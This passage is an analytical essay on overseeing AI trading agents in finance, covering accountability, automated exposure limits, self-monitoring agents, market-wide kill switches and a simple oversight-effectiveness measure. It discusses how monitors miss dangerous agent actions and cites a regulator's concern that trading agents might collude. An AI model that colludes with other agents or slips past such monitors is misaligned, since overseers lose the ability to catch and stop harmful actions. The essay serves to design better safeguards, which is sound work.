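A more basic objection is that it may be pointless to hold people accountable for something they cannot stop. In 2024 Hall warned that heads of trading would be responsible if AI strategies went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. A head of trading cannot step in when a strategy goes wrong within a second, but holding them responsible still makes sense if they could decide beforehand how much the strategy was allowed to trade. It is pointless if they merely signed a form, or if the firm bought a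 model that nobody there could limit or switch off.

Regulators have not been very clear about what they expect of human monitors. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in November that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. The FCA had just published findings on good practice in the use of AI, but Rundle said they revealed little about what it expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Manheim and Homewood also accept that a firm could meet their conditions for meaningful oversight without being sure that anyone is accountable.

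They still see value in reviewing failures that nobody prevented. A review gives managers a reason to reduce risks, helps the firm avoid a repeat and warns other firms. For the same reasons, they oppose letting companies keep accidents secret or settle them without assigning fault. But the warning can come late. Other banks waited two years to read what had happened at Citigroup.

### Built-in limits and ambiguous cases

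*Illusion of Control* proposes three automated safeguards: circuit breakers that adjust to conditions, constraints placed on models in advance, and agents that monitor themselves. People would receive only the ambiguous cases.

The main argument for this is speed, and it is a strong one. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an automatic freeze that reacted to one minute of price movement prevented most of the fall after a false headline. People at Knight and Citigroup needed more than a minute to work out what was happening.

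The last part of the proposal is harder to defend, because a person or system must decide which cases are ambiguous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. It refers 50 actions to a person, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Even a perfect reviewer can stop only those 12. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of them stops about eight, so about 12 of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead.

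The referral helps the reviewer. Dangerous actions make up 24 percent of the 50 referred cases, compared with 0.2 percent of the original 10,000, so the tendency to miss rare targets should be much weaker. But eight dangerous actions never reached the reviewer because the agent considered them safe. Self-monitoring is a poor way to find an agent's worst mistakes because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help. A separate checker that doesn't read the agent's explanations, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, is more promising.

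The people who receive the difficult cases may also be badly prepared for them because, as Bainbridge argued long ago, skills fade without practice. A reviewer who sees only strange cases may forget what a normal one looks like. To prevent this, a firm could add 50 ordinary or already solved cases a day, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. That is expensive for work the software could do by itself, and a manager trying to save money will be tempted to cancel it.

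Manheim and Homewood argue that automatic limits are sufficient without human oversight only if designers can formally describe the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must work. Engineers can do this for a fuel injector, but it is harder for a market, partly because traders change their behaviour when they learn about a limit, as Chinese investors did in 2016.

A safeguard can also stop working when the software stays the same but its use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. If a company starts using the car to transport children, the passengers can no longer do that. A trading firm could make the same mistake by letting a program run overnight with limits meant for when somebody is at the desk.

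But the objection about unforeseen cases is weaker than it seems. A limit on total exposure works regardless of what causes a fault, so a working one would have stopped Knight's router even though nobody had foreseen that old code would be reactivated. People don't necessarily handle surprises well either, and Knight's engineers made this one worse.

Automatic limits are most vulnerable when a fault stays within all of them or corrupts the data they use. At Citigroup, a failed data feed disabled the warning that should have revealed the size of the order. A limit can at least reject an order when the data it needs is missing. Limits are less likely to catch a program that loses a little money every day, but people have days or weeks to notice it.

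### A stop button for the whole market

Limits inside one firm can do little about harm that arises between firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warned that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in interacting groups. The Bank considered that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability.

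According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was concerned that agents at different institutions might react to the same information and move deposits and investments faster than before, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended, so someone watching a single agent would see nothing wrong. The committee thought the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence.

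Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall said in a speech that month that trading agents might collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

Breeden had already raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

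A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify their orders. Business Quarter notes that institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was authorized to do. Without such records, the authorities would have to stop all trading or trust each firm's own labels. Stopping the agents could also make a crash worse if some of them were buying while others sold.

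The Bank is studying these problems in Project Logos, in which language-model agents manage investments in a simulated market. The Bank's partners in the project are the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. Breeden said the work could show which features of an agent lead to herding, and whether designers could add public policy goals to an agent's objectives.

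Breeden also wants AI to transform how central banks monitor risk. AI agents could combine many kinds of data to suggest how a crisis might develop, possibly using a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system. Officials would get earlier warning but still make the decisions.

A central bank could go further and automate part of its response. Suppose officials need five hours to agree on an emergency loan. If customers withdraw 2 percent of a bank's original deposits every hour, the bank will have lost 10 percent by then. If the customers' agents withdraw 15 percent an hour, it will have lost 75 percent. At that rate, a rule that lends automatically once 5 percent of deposits have gone would act after 20 minutes.

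Such a rule would also act when it shouldn't. Suppose a crisis occurs on one day in 2,500, and the trigger detects 99 percent of crises but goes off by mistake on 1 percent of ordinary days. There would be about 25 false alarms for every real crisis. Banks that knew about the rule might also keep less cash in reserve.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. A bank can repay a short-term loan it didn't need, at little cost to anyone. Closing the share market by mistake is worse, because a company that had to sell shares that afternoon can't go back and do it. So it makes more sense to automate a small, secured loan than a general shutdown. Officials would still have to decide whether the bank was temporarily short of cash or insolvent, which they can't tell from a fast outflow of deposits.

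### Control and oversight

Some of this dispute comes from using one word for two things. Manheim and Homewood define *control* as operational measures that work before or during a system's use, and *oversight* as either policy and governance or review after the event. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs the damage or gives people an incentive to improve. Oversight can prevent harm only with control, because an alert cannot prevent harm unless somebody or something can act on it.

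When *Illusion of Control* calls human oversight illusory, it mainly means attempts to intervene while a program is trading, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. The regulators who want accountability for the whole process are talking about governance, which is oversight. A firm could follow both pieces of advice by putting an exposure limit on every program and making a named executive responsible for choosing the limits. The AI Act adds to the confusion because its article on "human oversight" also covers the ability to stop a system, which is another form of control.

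The boundary between a system and its overseer is not always obvious. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line where a person inspects the finished goods. Managers can regard the inspector as the line's overseer or as part of a larger system that includes the line. The inspector's job is the same either way, but the second view makes it harder to forget that the inspector also makes mistakes. A bank that regards its reviewers as part of the system has a reason to measure how many errors they miss.

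For cases where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple one:

effectiveness = coverage × detection × remediation

For a trading firm, coverage could be the share of faults in programs somebody is monitoring. Detection is the share of those faults that the monitor notices, and remediation is the share of noticed faults that the firm stops in time. Applying the measure to invented figures shows why the same improvement can help a lot in one place and very little in another.

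| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Faults stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher of a trading program | 90% | 70% | 50% | 32% |
| Two watchers whose misses are unrelated | 90% | 91% | 50% | 41% |
| One watcher, with a limit that slows the losses | 90% | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| One reviewer of letters that the bank can still correct | 90% | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| Two reviewers of the same letters | 90% | 91% | 95% | 78% |

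A second person adds nine percentage points to the fast trading program and 18 to the letters. The trading firm should spend on the limit first, because half the faults its watcher notices can no longer be stopped. The bank has time to correct its letters, so it gains more from finding additional errors.

Organisations that use generative AI seem to be reaching a similar conclusion. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) studied eight of them for *Beyond the Principle* and found three common arrangements: the AI made recommendations and users verified them; people did the main work and the AI contributed at set points; or the AI carried out a sequence of steps while people supervised at certain stages and handled exceptions. Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice of arrangement to six characteristics of the task and argue that uniform oversight fails. But their framework describes what the organisations considered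 workable, which may differ from what catches the most errors.
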